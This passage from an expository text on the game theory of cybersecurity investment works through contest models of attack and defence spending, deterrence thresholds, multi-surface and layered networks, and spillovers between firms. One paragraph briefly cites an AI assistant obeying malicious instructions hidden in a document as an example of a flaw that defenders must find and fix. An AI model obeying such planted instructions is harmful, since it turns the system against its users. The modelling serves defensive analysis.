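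A firm that makes breaches less costly, for example by keeping better backups, also makes them more likely, because it has less reason to defend itself. Halving *V* to 150 raises the breach probability from 0.25 to 0.40, but the firm is still better off, since its total expected cost falls from 131 to 96. Halving the attacker's gain to 50 instead would reduce the firm's total cost further, to about 80, and lower the breach probability to 0.14, because the attacker would spend only about 6. Measures that make stolen data hard to sell can therefore be worth more to the firm than measures that reduce its own losses by the same proportion.

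If wider AI deployment multiplies both *B* and *V* by the same factor, B/(B + V) stays the same and both sides spend proportionally more, so the cancellation still holds with a real attacker. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, more capable AI raises the firm's loss and so lowers its breach probability, but that improvement disappears if the thief's gain rises in the same proportion.

### What fixes the marginal effort ratio

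The two stopping conditions also determine *R*, the marginal effort ratio, and they do so for any smooth contest success function. An attacker who is spending a positive amount stops when *B* times the rise in breach probability from one more dollar equals 1, so that rise must be 1/B. The defender stops when *V* times the fall from one more dollar equals 1, so that fall must be 1/V. Dividing the first by the second gives

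R = (1/B)/(1/V) = V/B

which is 3 in the example. The derivation never uses the formula for *p*. A better hacking tool changes how much each side spends and how often attacks succeed, but once both sides have adjusted, *R* returns to the ratio of the stakes.

The table shows this for *B* = 100 and *V* = 300, using the ratio form with different effectiveness weights and exponents.

| Technology | Attack | Defence | Breach probability | R |
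|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, *m* = 1 | 18.8 | 56.3 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Attack twice as effective | 24.0 | 72.0 | 0.40 | 3 |
| Attack ten times as effective | 17.8 | 53.3 | 0.77 | 3 |
| Defence twice as effective | 12.2 | 36.7 | 0.14 | 3 |
| Equal weights, *m* = 0.5 | 11.6 | 34.8 | 0.37 | 3 |

The breach probability ranges from 0.14 to 0.77 while *R* stays at 3, so *R* alone isn't enough to tell which side usually wins. With equal weights and *m* = 1, p = 1/(1 + R), so a higher *R* goes with a less likely breach, the opposite of what many people would expect. The attacker's next dollar has the larger effect because the defender has more to lose and has already spent more.

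Both sides spend more as attacks become more effective, until the breach probability reaches one half. Here that happens when a dollar of attack does three times as much as a dollar of defence. The attacker then spends 25 and the defender 75. Beyond that point, the defender cuts back because it gets so little for its money, and the attacker no longer needs to spend as much.

*R* equals V/B only if effort is measured in money. If it is measured in hours, V/B has to be multiplied by the attacker's hourly cost divided by the defender's. For example, if the attacker's hours cost a third as much as the defender's, an *R* of 3 in dollars is an *R* of 1 in hours. Cheaper effort has the same effect as better technology. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) derives the equilibrium for two rivals who value the prize equally but pay different prices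 for effort. Both spend the same amount of money, but the one with the lower price gets more effort for it and wins more often.

The result also requires both sides to be free to adjust their spending. Suppose the attacker would like to spend 18.75 but can raise only 10. The defender's best reply is about 45, the breach probability is 0.18, and *R* is about 4.5. *R* is above 3 because the attacker can't spend more, even though its next dollar would return about $1.50. The defender's spending also depends only on the losses that the person who sets the security budget takes into account. A firm that passes half of its losses on to customers behaves as though *V* were half as large, which lowers *R*.

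In the difference form, *R* is k_A/k_D at every level of spending, so it can equal V/B only by coincidence. Otherwise, one or both sides want to keep changing their effort, and either at least one side ends up spending nothing or no fixed pair of efforts lasts. Jia and colleagues noted this problem.

### When the contest is too decisive

The ratio form can run into the same trouble if the exponent is too high. For a general *m*, one more unit of attack raises the breach probability by mp(1 − p)/a, and the stopping conditions become

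a = mp(1 − p)B and d = mp(1 − p)V

The efforts are still in the ratio B/V, so p = Bᵐ/(Bᵐ + Vᵐ). But these conditions only find a point where small changes do not pay. The attacker can also give up altogether and keep its money, so the attack has to at least break even:

pB − a = pB(1 − m(1 − p)) ≥ 0

This requires m(1 − p) to be no more than 1. Replacing 1 − p with Vᵐ/(Bᵐ + Vᵐ) gives the condition

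m ≤ 1 + (B/V)ᵐ

when *B* is at most *V*. The defender's matching condition is then satisfied too, because the side with the larger stake has less reason to quit.

Häfner and Nöldeke (2016), in *Payoff Shares in Two-Player Contests*, prove that an equivalent condition is sufficient as well as necessary. In their model, the rivals compete for a common prize with unequal effectiveness weights. The result also holds for unequal stakes if each side's effort is measured as a fraction of its own stake. When *m* is above 1, the return on an extra dollar first rises with effort and then falls. The attacker does best by spending until that return has fallen to one dollar, provided that this is no worse than spending nothing.

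Any exponent up to 1 passes the test, whatever the stakes. The highest exponent that passes is 2 when the stakes are equal, but it falls quickly as they diverge, to about 1.25 if the defender has three times as much at stake and about 1.08 if it has ten times as much. In hacking, the victim often loses far more than the thief gains, so even a moderately decisive contest can fail the test.

When *m* = 2 and the stakes are still 100 and 300, the formulas give an attack of 18, a defence of 54 and a breach probability of 0.10. The attacker would spend 18 for an expected gain of 10, so it quits. The defender then has no reason to keep spending 54 and cuts its budget. That makes an attack worthwhile again, and the attacker returns.

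The contest does have an equilibrium, but the attacker has to choose at random whether to attack. In this example the defender spends 50 every year, while the attacker spends 50 with probability ⅓ and nothing otherwise. An attack of 50 against a defence of 50 succeeds half the time, so its expected gain of 50 just covers its cost, and an attack of any other size would lose money. The defender's expected cost is 100, made up of 50 for protection and ⅓ × ½ × 300 = 50 in losses, and no other budget would lower it.

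The average breach probability is one in six, or about 0.17, compared with the formula's 0.10. In a year with an attack, *R* is 1 instead of 3, because the defender has to set its budget knowing that the chance of an attack is only one in three.

With equal stakes and an exponent above 2, both sides have to randomise their spending. *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* (Ewerhart, 2014) shows that each side then chooses among infinitely many separate spending levels, which get closer together towards zero. In Ewerhart's calculations for *m* = 3 and stakes of 100, each side spends about 60 with probability 0.79, about 14 with probability 0.14, and smaller sums the rest of the time. Amounts in between do worse because they are too small to beat an opponent who spends heavily and larger than needed against one who spends little. On average, the attacker breaks even, and the defender's spending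 and losses total 100, the same as if it had spent nothing on defence and suffered a certain breach.

*On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest* (Ewerhart, 2024) later proved that the two-player contest has exactly one equilibrium in randomised strategies, so the model still makes a definite prediction. It also cites work by Alcalde and Dahm showing that in many contests in this range, average spending and the chances of winning are the same as if the larger effort always won. The example with stakes of 100 and 300 already reaches those values at *m* = 2, with an average attack of 16.7, an average defence of 50 and a breach probability of one in six. The same figures therefore apply whether the exponent is 2 or 5, but the formula Bᵐ/(Bᵐ + Vᵐ) would be wrong in either case.

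## When does defence make attack unprofitable?

A firm usually builds its defences before a particular attacker arrives, and the attacker can inspect them before deciding how much to spend. Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue (2008), in *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment*, criticised managers for ignoring this response and treating security like any other investment. A firm that moves first can deter the attacker by building enough protection. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to an action and a follower sees it and responds.

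### The deterrence threshold

Suppose again that p = a/(a + d) and that each unit of effort costs one dollar. Once the defender has committed to *d*, the attacker's stopping condition is the same as before, Bd/(a + d)² = 1, which gives

a = √(Bd) − d

This reaches zero at d = B. The first dollar of attack succeeds with a probability of about 1/d, so it is worth B/d to the attacker, and every later dollar is worth less. Once *d* reaches *B*, even the first dollar does not pay for itself. The deterrence threshold is therefore *B*, the attacker's gain from a breach. Below the threshold, the breach probability is

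p = 1 − √(d/B)

The table shows the attacker's response when *B* = 100 and the defender's total cost, protection plus expected losses, at each level of defence.

| Defence | Attack | Breach probability | Total cost if V = 300 | Total cost if V = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 | 18.75 | 0.75 | 231.25 | 118.75 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.50 | 175 | 100 |
| 56.25 | 18.75 | 0.25 | 131.25 | 93.75 |
| 81 | 9 | 0.10 | 111 | 96 |
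| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The defender minimises V(1 − √(d/B)) + d. Setting the derivative to zero gives d = V²/(4B), which is below the threshold only if V is less than 2B. If V is 2B or more, every dollar up to the threshold saves at least a dollar, so full deterrence is worth buying.

With *V* = 300, the defender spends 100 and no attack comes. Its total cost is 100, compared with 131.25 when both sides choose at the same time. With *V* = 150, the defender does best to spend 56.25 and accept a breach probability of 0.25. Its total cost is then 93.75, only slightly below the 96 it would pay if both sides chose at the same time. Full deterrence would raise the total cost by 6.25, to 100, which a firm that could not survive a breach might be willing to pay.

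Moving first changes the value of a dollar of defence. In the second case, the defender's last dollar would save 50 cents in expected losses if the attacker kept spending 18.75. But the attacker responds by spending about 33 cents less, which saves the defender another 50 cents. The marginal effort ratio *R* is therefore 3, although V/B is only 1.5. With a committed defender, R = V/(2B − V), so as *V* approaches 2*B*, *R* grows without limit and the breach probability falls to zero. At that threshold nobody attacks, even though one more dollar of attack would raise the breach probability by about a percentage point and one more dollar of defence would not change it.

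A defender that moves first and has less at stake than the attacker should commit less than it would under simultaneous choice. If *V* is only 50, the firm should commit 6.25 rather than about 11, because at these levels more defence provokes more attack. *Information Security Investment When Hackers Disseminate Knowledge* studies a longer contest in which hackers share what they learn. It finds that the hacker invests most when both sides move at once and the firm invests most when it leads. The simple contest gives the same result for the hacker, but gives the same result for the firm only when *V* is greater than *B*.

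The threshold also depends on the decisiveness *m*. With *m* = 2, small attacks achieve so little that a defence just above 50 deters an attacker who would gain 100. With *m* = 0.5, no defence budget deters the attacker, because the first few cents spent on attack always earn more than they cost. Against a defence of 100, the attacker would still spend about 9 and succeed 23 per cent of the time. A firm would therefore learn more about deterrence from evidence on how the first small amounts of attack effort perform than from evidence on typical attacks.

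An attacker's fixed costs reduce the defence needed to deter it. The attacker's profit from its best response is (√B − √d)², which is 6.25 against a defence of 56.25. If it had to spend more than 6.25 on tools before it could start, a defence of 56.25 would deter it, instead of 100. Ebel and Mitra expect real attacks and defences to involve large fixed costs, but leave them out of their model.

### The price of deterrence

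*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) extends the Gordon–Loeb model by adding an attacker who responds to the defence. It adapts a weapons model posed around 1951 at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute. The firm pays to lower *s*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The attacker then makes *n* independent attempts at a cost of *c* each and needs only one success, so the breach probability is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

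An attempt is worth making only if *sB* is greater than *c*. The attacker gives up once *s* falls to about *c/B*, or exactly 1 − exp(−*c/B*) in Ebel and Mitra's version, which allows fractions of an attempt. They call the spending that lowers *s* to this level the price of deterrence.

In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, both stakes are 10, each attempt costs 1, and a defence of *d* reduces the chance of success per attempt from 0.75 to 0.75/(1 + d). The price of deterrence is 6.88. As the firm's spending rises towards that level, the attacker first makes more attempts, from about 1.9 against an undefended system to about 3.7 against a defence of 2.15, and then gradually gives up. Ebel and Mitra compare this with the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

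Spending 6.88 is worthwhile here because doing nothing would cost the firm 9.3 on average. A Gordon–Loeb firm that expected exactly one attempt would spend only about 1.7. Deterrence is worthwhile even though *V* equals *B*, so the ratio form's 2*B* rule does not apply here. Partial protection does little against an attacker who can try again. At the peak of the attack, each attempt has a 24 per cent chance of success, but repeated attempts give the attacker a 63 per cent chance of getting in.

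For a broad class of protection functions, Ebel and Mitra show that the firm's best decision is always one of three: spend enough to deter attacks completely, buy some protection and accept attacks, or spend nothing. A small change in the system can abruptly change which of these is best. In one example, a successful attack would cost the firm $100,000 and gain the attacker the same amount, and each attempt costs the attacker $10,000. If an attempt initially has a 0.79 chance of success, the firm should spend about $90,000 on deterrence, but if that chance is much above 0.80, it should spend nothing. Gordon and Loeb's ceiling on security spending, 37 per cent of the expected loss, therefore fails badly when attackers respond to the firm's protection.

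### Finding flaws and repairing breaches

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) gives conditions under which a defender can fix every flaw in an AI system, such as an assistant that may obey malicious instructions hidden in a document, instead of discouraging attackers. Suppose there are *N* possible attacks, each unfixed attack has at least a probability ε of turning up in each round of testing, and every repair works and lasts. The defender then eventually fixes them all, and the probability that any remains after *t* rounds is at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ. For 1,000 attacks and ε = 0.01, about 1,000 rounds are enough for 95 per cent confidence that none remains.

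A defender can block all the attacks far sooner if each repair works against a whole family of them. If each round tests one of 1,000 attacks at random, blocking them one at a time takes about 7,500 rounds on average. This falls to about 30 rounds if the attacks form ten equal families and one repair covers a family. But new attacks become possible when, for example, an AI system starts to accept longer conversations. The defender may then block every particular attack eventually and still have some flaw open at every moment, which is a good reason to make the search for flaws unprofitable.

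Majumdar and Chavan model that search as the race derived earlier, followed by a repair. The attacker chooses an effort *a*, pays *c* per unit in advance, and finds the flaw at a rate of ua per month. The defender finds it at a rate of *y* per month, so the attacker wins with probability p = ua/(ua + y). The defender repairs a breach at a rate of μ per month, so an attacker who wins keeps access for 1/μ months on average. If the attacker gains B′ and the defender loses V′ for each month of access, the stakes are B = B′/μ and V = V′/μ.

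The repair rate does not appear in the formula for *p*, because repair starts only after the attacker has won the race. It matters because it changes how much the attacker wants to win. If the defender repairs breaches twice as fast, a thief has half as long to use the stolen access, so *B* halves and the thief has less reason to search in the first place. The first unit of search effort brings in uB/y and costs *c*, so the attacker stays away when

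yμ ≥ uB′/c

The defender can therefore deter the attacker by finding flaws faster, repairing breaches faster, or both. In Majumdar and Chavan's main example, u = c = 1 and B′ = 4, so the product of the two rates has to reach 4. If both rates are 1, the attacker joins the race and wins half the time. Raising both to 2, or either one to 4, deters it.

Whether deterrence is worthwhile depends on κ, the cost of raising the defender's discovery rate by one unit. The next table shows the best decision when V′ = 8, the repair rate stays at 1, and the defender already finds flaws at a rate of 1.

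| Cost of discovery, κ | Best discovery rate | Breach probability | What the defender does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 1 | 0.50 | Buys nothing extra |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 0.33 | Buys some and accepts attacks |
| 1 or less | 4 | 0 | Deters |

These are Majumdar and Chavan's three investment regimes. In general, a defender whose existing discovery rate does not deter attack should invest enough to deter it when κ is at most V′c/(2uB′). If κ, *c* and *u* all equal 1, V′ must be at least 2B′, the same rule as in the simple contest.

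The defender can often pay for faster repair too. Suppose that raising the repair rate by one unit costs 2, while κ is still 1.5. The defender then does best with a discovery rate of 1.09 and a repair rate of 1.63. The breach probability is one third, the same as when only discovery could improve, so counting breaches alone would not show the benefit of faster repair. But the average time an attacker spends inside the system falls from 0.33 months to 0.20, and the defender's total cost falls from 3.83 to 3.03.

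Combining discovery and repair can also lower the cost of deterrence. In an example with illustrative costs of 0.6 per unit for discovery, 1.2 for repair and 0.6 for attack effort, Majumdar and Chavan find that deterrence costs 2.58 through both, compared with 3.40 through discovery alone. Their simulations draw random waiting times from the same model, so the close match with the formulas confirms the algebra but does not show how real attackers behave.

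The threshold also depends on the attacker paying for its whole search in advance. If it instead paid *c* per unit of effort for each month the race lasted, its expected profit would be a(uB − c)/(ua + y). This is positive whenever uB is greater than *c*, however quickly the defender finds flaws. Faster discovery would make the attacker less likely to win, but it would also end the race sooner and so reduce what the attacker pays. Only faster repair, which lowers *B*, could then deter the attacker. Improving repair is therefore safer for a defender who does not know how its attackers pay for their searches.

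### Attackers who cannot see the defence

Deterrence requires the attacker to know how strong the defence is, but attackers often cannot tell. *Commitment and Observability in Games (1995)* found that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the leader's advantage. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* found that the advantage also vanishes in contests where the follower must pay to observe the leader's effort, however small the payment.

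The earlier example with *B* = 100 and *V* = 300 shows why. Suppose the attacker expects a defence of 100 and would have to pay a little to check. It has no reason to pay to confirm what it already believes, so it stays away. But then the firm could secretly spend almost nothing and save nearly 100. An attacker who anticipates this will attack, and both sides end up choosing the same efforts as if they had moved simultaneously, 18.75 for the attacker and 56.25 for the firm. The firm's total expected cost is then 131.25, so it gains nothing from moving first.

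This argument assumes that the firm's spending is predictable. If the firm varies its budget at random, the attacker has a reason to observe it, and a firm with more at stake than the attacker can then keep its first-mover advantage.

Ebel and Mitra assume that the attacker knows an attempt's chance of success, and suggest that it could estimate this through reconnaissance, such as scanning the firm's network. Reconnaissance is itself costly, so this alone does not answer the objection. The analysis of tournaments in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* offers a better answer. There, the follower can pay to observe how effective the leader's effort was, rather than the effort itself, and the leader keeps its full advantage if observation is cheap enough. A network scan seems closer to this case, because it reveals which defences work rather than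 what the firm paid for them. It reveals less about defences that act only after a break-in, such as monitoring and fast repair.

Real attackers may also be less calculating than the theory requires. *The Fragility of Commitment* confirms that small observation costs destroy the leader's advantage in many standard games, but finds that the advantage returns when players sometimes make mistakes but still tend to choose better options. In an experiment with a cyber-security game, Aggarwal reports that players attacked less often when they had full information about their opponents than when they had none, while the share of defensive actions stayed the same. This fits the idea that visible defences discourage attacks, although a laboratory game is weak evidence of how much a professional criminal learns from a scan.

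### Attackers who are not after money

The attacker's gain *B* does not have to be money. An intelligence agency might pay 1,000 for files that a thief could sell for 100. The deterrence threshold against the agency is then 1,000, far more than a firm with *V* = 300 should spend. If the firm spends 100, it deters every thief, but the agency would spend about 216 on an attack and succeed 68 per cent of the time. If the firm knew that the agency was its only likely attacker, it would do best to spend 22.5 and accept an 85 per cent chance of a breach.

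A firm that misjudges *B* can therefore pay for deterrence and still be attacked. Ebel and Mitra note that either side could gain by spreading false estimates of the stakes. They also concede that some attackers may be irrational, and suggest that future work plan for the worst case instead of assuming that the attacker maximises profit.

In *Preventive-Reactive Defense Tradeoffs in Resource Allocation Contests*, Paarporn and Xu model an attacker that cannot be deterred. It has a fixed budget and uses all of it to do as much harm as possible. The defender also has a fixed budget, which it divides between preventing breaches and recovering from them. Each computer's breach probability follows the ratio form, with only preventive spending counted as defence. Spending on recovery shortens the time that the attacker controls a breached computer.

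Suppose a firm with one computer has a budget of 40 and faces an attack of 10. Recovery takes 1 + 10/(5 + e) weeks on average, where *e* is spending on faster recovery. If the firm spends everything on prevention, the breach probability is 0.20 and recovery takes three weeks, so the attacker controls the computer for an average of 0.60 weeks. The firm minimises this average by moving about 10.5 from prevention to recovery. The breach probability rises to 0.25, but recovery takes only 1.65 weeks, so the average falls to 0.42 weeks.

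A firm should spend more of its budget on recovery as the attacker gets stronger. Against an attack of 250, it should spend everything on recovery, because prevention would hardly lower the breach probability. It should spend the whole budget on prevention only when the attacker is weak and recovery is already quick. In Paarporn and Xu's own example with three computers, about a quarter of the budget goes to recovery even against a very weak attacker.

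In that model the defender does not know which computers the attacker has breached. Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn (2025), in *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals*, add imperfect alarms and treat the attack on each computer as fixed. They find that the defender should move money from recovery to prevention as alarms improve. Accurate alarms let the defender concentrate recovery on the computers that need it, so a smaller recovery budget goes further. Their numerical solutions show the same pattern and are stronger evidence than their proof, which accounts for how an alarm raises the defender's suspicion but not for how the absence of one lowers it. The proportional saving compared with having no alarms is greatest when attacks rarely succeed.

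## What if there are many ways in, or many victims?

A company's network usually has many ways in, such as its email, its remote logins and its connections to suppliers. Each way in that needs its own defence is called an attack surface, or "surface". Economists call a system "weakest-link" if breaching any one surface gives the attacker the whole prize. *A Formal and Deployable Gaming Operation to Defend IT/OT Networks* (Pal, Bluestein and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the 2021 attack on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline, where losing a single point was enough to disrupt the business.

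### When one breach is enough

Small risks add up quickly in a weakest-link system. If ten surfaces each have a 0.05 chance of a breach in a year, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the chance of at least one breach is about 0.40. Without independence, that chance could be as low as 0.05, if all ten surfaces ran the same software and always failed together, or as high as 0.50, if no two ever failed in the same year.

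Many surfaces also dilute the defence. In the running example, an attack of 10 against a defence of 40 succeeds with probability 0.20. If the defender has to divide the 40 equally among four surfaces, an attacker who puts all 10 into one of them faces a defence of 10 and succeeds half the time.

Under the ratio form, the attacker can do even better by dividing the attack as well. An attack of 2.5 on each surface meets a defence of 10, so each attempt has a 0.20 chance of success, and at least one of the four succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59. The breach probability nearly triples across the three cases, but the marginal effort ratio *R* is 4 in all of them if the defender spreads any extra defence evenly.

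These figures depend on how the modeller counts surfaces. Counting each of the four as two would raise the breach probability to 0.83 with the same budgets, because under scale invariance the attacker is as likely to win a small contest as a large one with the same ratio of attack to defence. The count should therefore include only surfaces that need separate spending. Some defences, such as staff who watch the whole network, protect every surface at once. If the defender spent half of the 40 on shared protection, each surface would have a defence of 25, and the attacker's best chance would fall from 0.59 to 0.32.

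Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, worked out what happens when both sides also choose how much effort to make. A weakest-link system, which engineers call a series system, works only if every component works. Each component has its own contest in the ratio form, and the defender and attacker simultaneously choose their effort on every component.

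The outcome on one surface matters only if all the others hold. This reduces both sides' incentives by the same factor, so the ratio of their efforts on each surface still equals the ratio of their stakes. With *m* = 1, each surface is therefore still breached with probability p = B/(B + V). With *n* surfaces, each side spends a fraction p(1 − p)ⁿ of its stake on each one, and the whole system survives with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies these formulas to the earlier stakes of *B* = 100 and *V* = 300.

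| Surfaces | Total attack | Total defence | Breach probability | Defender's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 56.3 | 0.25 | 131 |
| 2 | 28.1 | 84.4 | 0.44 | 216 |
| 3 | 31.6 | 94.9 | 0.58 | 268 |
| 4 | 31.6 | 94.9 | 0.68 | 300 |

*R* is 3 in every row because it equals V/B. With four surfaces, the defender's total cost equals the full loss of 300, so defending is no better than giving up. In general, defence stops being worthwhile when the number of surfaces exceeds 1 + V/B. If the two sides have equal stakes, defending is no better than giving up with only two surfaces.

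Beyond this point, the defender has to randomise. Hausken concludes that the defender gives up and the attacker takes the system while spending almost nothing, but that cannot be an equilibrium, because a defender who faced almost no attack would want to defend again. With five surfaces, the defender spends about 98 in three years out of four, on average, and nothing in the others, while the attacker spends about 25 every year. The breach probability is then 0.75, and the defender's average cost is still 300.

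The attacker can also move effort between surfaces more freely than the defender can. In Hausken's model, if one surface becomes more expensive to attack, the attacker shifts effort to the others, and the defender has to strengthen them in response. If one surface becomes more expensive to defend, the defender spends less on all of them, because strong protection elsewhere is wasted when one surface is weak.

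### Networks and conflict between states

Lillethun and Sharma (2024), in *Strategic Cyberwarfare*, model a weakest-link contest between two countries as an all-pay auction instead of using the ratio form. The side that invests more in a surface wins it, and both sides pay what they invested. In their basic network, called a cluster, entry to any one system opens all the others.

The attacker then attacks only one surface, chosen at random, while the defender has to protect them all. With the same stakes as before and equal costs of effort, the breach probability is one sixth with one surface, one third with two and one half with three, and the defender's total cost is 100, 200 and 300 respectively. Defence therefore stops being worthwhile at three surfaces, compared with four under the ratio form, so the two models give similar limits on how many surfaces are worth defending.

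In Lillethun and Sharma's model, spending is highest when the attacker's stake equals the defender's stake divided by the number of surfaces. Better attack tools act like a larger stake for the attacker. They increase spending on both sides if the defender starts with the advantage, and reduce it if the attacker does. Lillethun and Sharma suggest that this explains why cyber conflict has grown and why small countries now take on large ones, but do not test this against data.

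In a star network, breaching the central system gives access to all the outer ones, but breaching an outer system gives access to no others. Lillethun and Sharma's example is the United States Office of Personnel Management, where a breach in 2015 exposed data on millions of government employees. A star costs as much to defend as a cluster with two surfaces, however many outer systems it has, because an attacker has only two ways to reach each outer system, directly or through the centre. This assumes that the defender protects the centre heavily. In equilibrium, the defender spends as much on the centre as on all the outer systems together.

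Pal and colleagues reach a less favourable view of star networks. They simulated attacks on networks of 500 machines, running each configuration 1,000 times, with 75 units of attack against 35 of defence. Branching, tree-shaped networks resisted intrusion about 50 per cent better than stars and densely connected meshes. They set a direct attack to succeed 90 per cent of the time against an undefended machine and 10 per cent against a defended one, however important the machine is, so a star's centre remains a single point of failure. They chose these probabilities themselves, so the simulations show how their assumptions combine and are not evidence about real networks.

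An attacker who gets into a cluster may also choose not to use all its access. In an extension of Lillethun and Sharma's model, each system the attacker exploits has some chance of revealing the intrusion, and discovery in one system expels the attacker from all of them. If that chance is 10 per cent and the attacker cares only about staying in, it does best to exploit nine or ten systems, even if it could reach hundreds. A defender who cares more about lasting intrusions than the attacker does may even prefer a large, noisy attack, because the defender is more likely to discover it.

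### How people attack in the laboratory

The attacker's best strategy depends on the contest success function. Under the all-pay auction, the attacker should choose a single target at random, while under the ratio form it should attack all targets equally. *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2010) tested both predictions in an experiment. The attacker had to win at least one target, and the defender had to hold them all. Some contests used the auction rule, and others used a lottery, which is the ratio form with *m* = 1.

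Attackers chose a single random target more than 80 per cent of the time under the auction rule, much as the theory predicts. They also did so almost 45 per cent of the time under the lottery rule, where the theory predicts an even spread. Attacking a single target when the defence is evenly spread lowers the attacker's chance of success, from 0.59 to 0.50 in the example with four surfaces.

The result suggests that a model that assumes attackers calculate perfectly may overstate the danger of having many surfaces. It also means that a concentrated attack is weak evidence for the auction rule, since many people concentrate under either rule. Professional attackers might learn to do better than laboratory players, but they also have to work out the rule for themselves, which the players already knew.

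### Layers that an attacker must beat in turn

A network's structure helps the defender when it forces the attacker to win several contests instead of one. Many organisations put internet-facing machines, such as mail servers, in a separate zone and keep sensitive files behind a second barrier. *Resource Allocation in Two-Layered Cyber-Defense* (Atkinson and Kress, 2023) models an attacker who has to get through both barriers without being detected. Each layer is a race between penetration and detection, so the chance of getting through it follows the ratio form. The chance of a breach is the two layers' chances multiplied together.

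If both sides in the running example split their effort equally across two layers, the attacker gets through each layer with probability 0.20 and through both with probability 0.04. A third layer would lower the breach probability to 0.008, even though the defender's total effort stays at 40. If the sides are evenly matched, the breach probability is 0.25 with two layers and 0.5ᴺ with *N* layers.

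When one layer is harder to attack than the other, both sides put more of their budgets into the harder one. Suppose that if both sides put the same share of their budgets into a layer, the attack would be three times as strong as the defence at the outer layer and a third as strong at the inner one. In equilibrium, both sides put a quarter of their budgets into the outer layer and three quarters into the inner one, and the attack succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. The defender could abandon a layer if it knew how the attacker had divided its budget, but the attacker must always put something into both.

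Layers are less useful if the attacker can profit without beating them all. Atkinson and Kress give the example of an employee who emails a critical file home and so leaves a copy on the mail server, outside the inner barrier. If there is a one-in-four chance of such a mistake, the breach probability in the running example rises from 0.04 to 0.08. An attacker may also settle for what it finds behind the first barrier. In the same example, it always continues if the outer zone is worth less than 12 per cent of the full prize. If the zone is worth more, the attacker sometimes puts all its effort into the outer layer and stops there.

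Layers can also discourage attackers from trying. They correspond to Hausken's parallel system, which fails only if every component fails. His results for it are the same as for the series system, but with attacker and defender swapped. With two layers and stakes of 100 for the attacker and 300 for the defender, the defender spends 25 every year, and the attacker spends 25 in one year out of three and nothing otherwise. Compared with a single layer, the breach probability falls from 0.25 to 0.08 and the defender's total cost falls from 131 to 50.

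Many surfaces can be safe if each has several layers. Suppose the defender divides the 40 equally among four surfaces with two layers each. The attacker's best plan is then to concentrate on one surface, which succeeds with probability 0.25 instead of 0.59. Hausken finds that with enough layers behind every surface, the number of surfaces no longer matters. But this assumes that the layers fail independently. If one stolen password opens both layers, the second adds nothing. Assuming independence therefore tends to overstate both the protection from layers and the danger of having many similar surfaces.

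### Several assets

A firm may also own several assets whose losses add up, such as two separate customer databases. *A Tullock-contest-based approach for cyber security investments* (Iliaev, Oren and Segev, 2023) models a defender who chooses how much to spend on each asset and an attacker with a limited budget who chooses how to divide its effort among them.

Suppose one database is worth 200 and the other 50 to both sides, and the budgets are again 10 for attack and 40 for defence. Under the ratio form, each side does best by dividing its budget in proportion to value. The larger database then has a defence of 32 against an attack of 8, and the smaller has a defence of 8 against an attack of 2. Each has a 0.20 chance of a breach, so the expected loss is 50, the same as for a single asset worth 250. The chance of at least one breach is higher, at 0.36, but losing both databases is less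 likely than losing the single asset. Dividing a defence therefore doesn't raise the expected loss when each breach loses only one part, as it does when one breach loses everything.

Iliaev and colleagues compare a defender who moves first, in view of the attacker, with one who moves at the same time as the attacker. They prove a tight upper bound on how much the defender can save by moving first. With a single asset and no limit on the attacker's budget, the earlier formulas imply that this saving is at most half, however much the defender has at stake.

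### How one firm's defence affects another

The assets may instead belong to different firms, each of which cares only about its own losses. Hausken's 2006 article describes three ways the firms' decisions can affect one another: the income, interdependence and substitution effects.

The income effect occurs when defence destroys some of the attacker's resources, as in the earlier password example. In one of Hausken's examples, six firms each own an asset worth 4, and an attacker with resources of 1 divides its effort equally among them. Each firm spends 0.65 and keeps 2.53 after its losses and security costs. If every unit of defence also destroyed half a unit of the attacker's resources, each firm would spend 0.33 and keep 3.67, and the attack would stop. A firm that makes an attacker's tool useless also protects the other five, but it has no reason to count their savings when it decides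 how much to spend.

The interdependence effect occurs when firms share a network, so an attack on one firm partly reaches the other, and each firm's defence partly protects the other. Suppose there are two copies of the earlier firm, which spends 40 to protect an asset worth 250 against an attack of 10. If half of the attack on each firm and half of its defence also reach the other, each spends only 31 because it relies partly on its neighbour's defence, which economists call free riding.

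Some connections are worse than this because they pass on a compromise automatically. *The Adversarial Discount* points to supply-chain attacks like the one on the software company SolarWinds, where a compromise of the supplier spreads to its customers. A customer's own defences cannot keep the compromise out, but they may limit what the attacker does with it.

The substitution effect works in the opposite direction. Hijacking became harder when American airports began screening passengers in 1973. According to an account that Hausken quotes, this encouraged terrorists to take hostages in other ways or to board planes abroad. Hackers can likewise move to an easier target.

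Suppose an attacker with a total effort of 20 can see the defences of the two firms and divides its effort to gain as much as possible. If both firms have a defence of 40, it attacks each with 10, and each has a breach probability of 0.20. If the first firm then raises its defence to 60, the attacker moves about 4 units to the second. The first firm's breach probability falls to 0.09 and the second firm's rises to 0.26, an increase more than half as large as the first firm's reduction.

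Both firms therefore have a reason to outdo each other. By Hausken's formula, they stop only when each spends 68.

| Situation | Defence per firm | Breach probability | Total cost per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate firms, fixed attack of 10 on each | 40 | 0.20 | 90 |
| Half of attack and defence reaches the other firm | 31 | 0.24 | 92 |
| Attacker divides 20 after seeing both defences | 68 | 0.13 | 100 |

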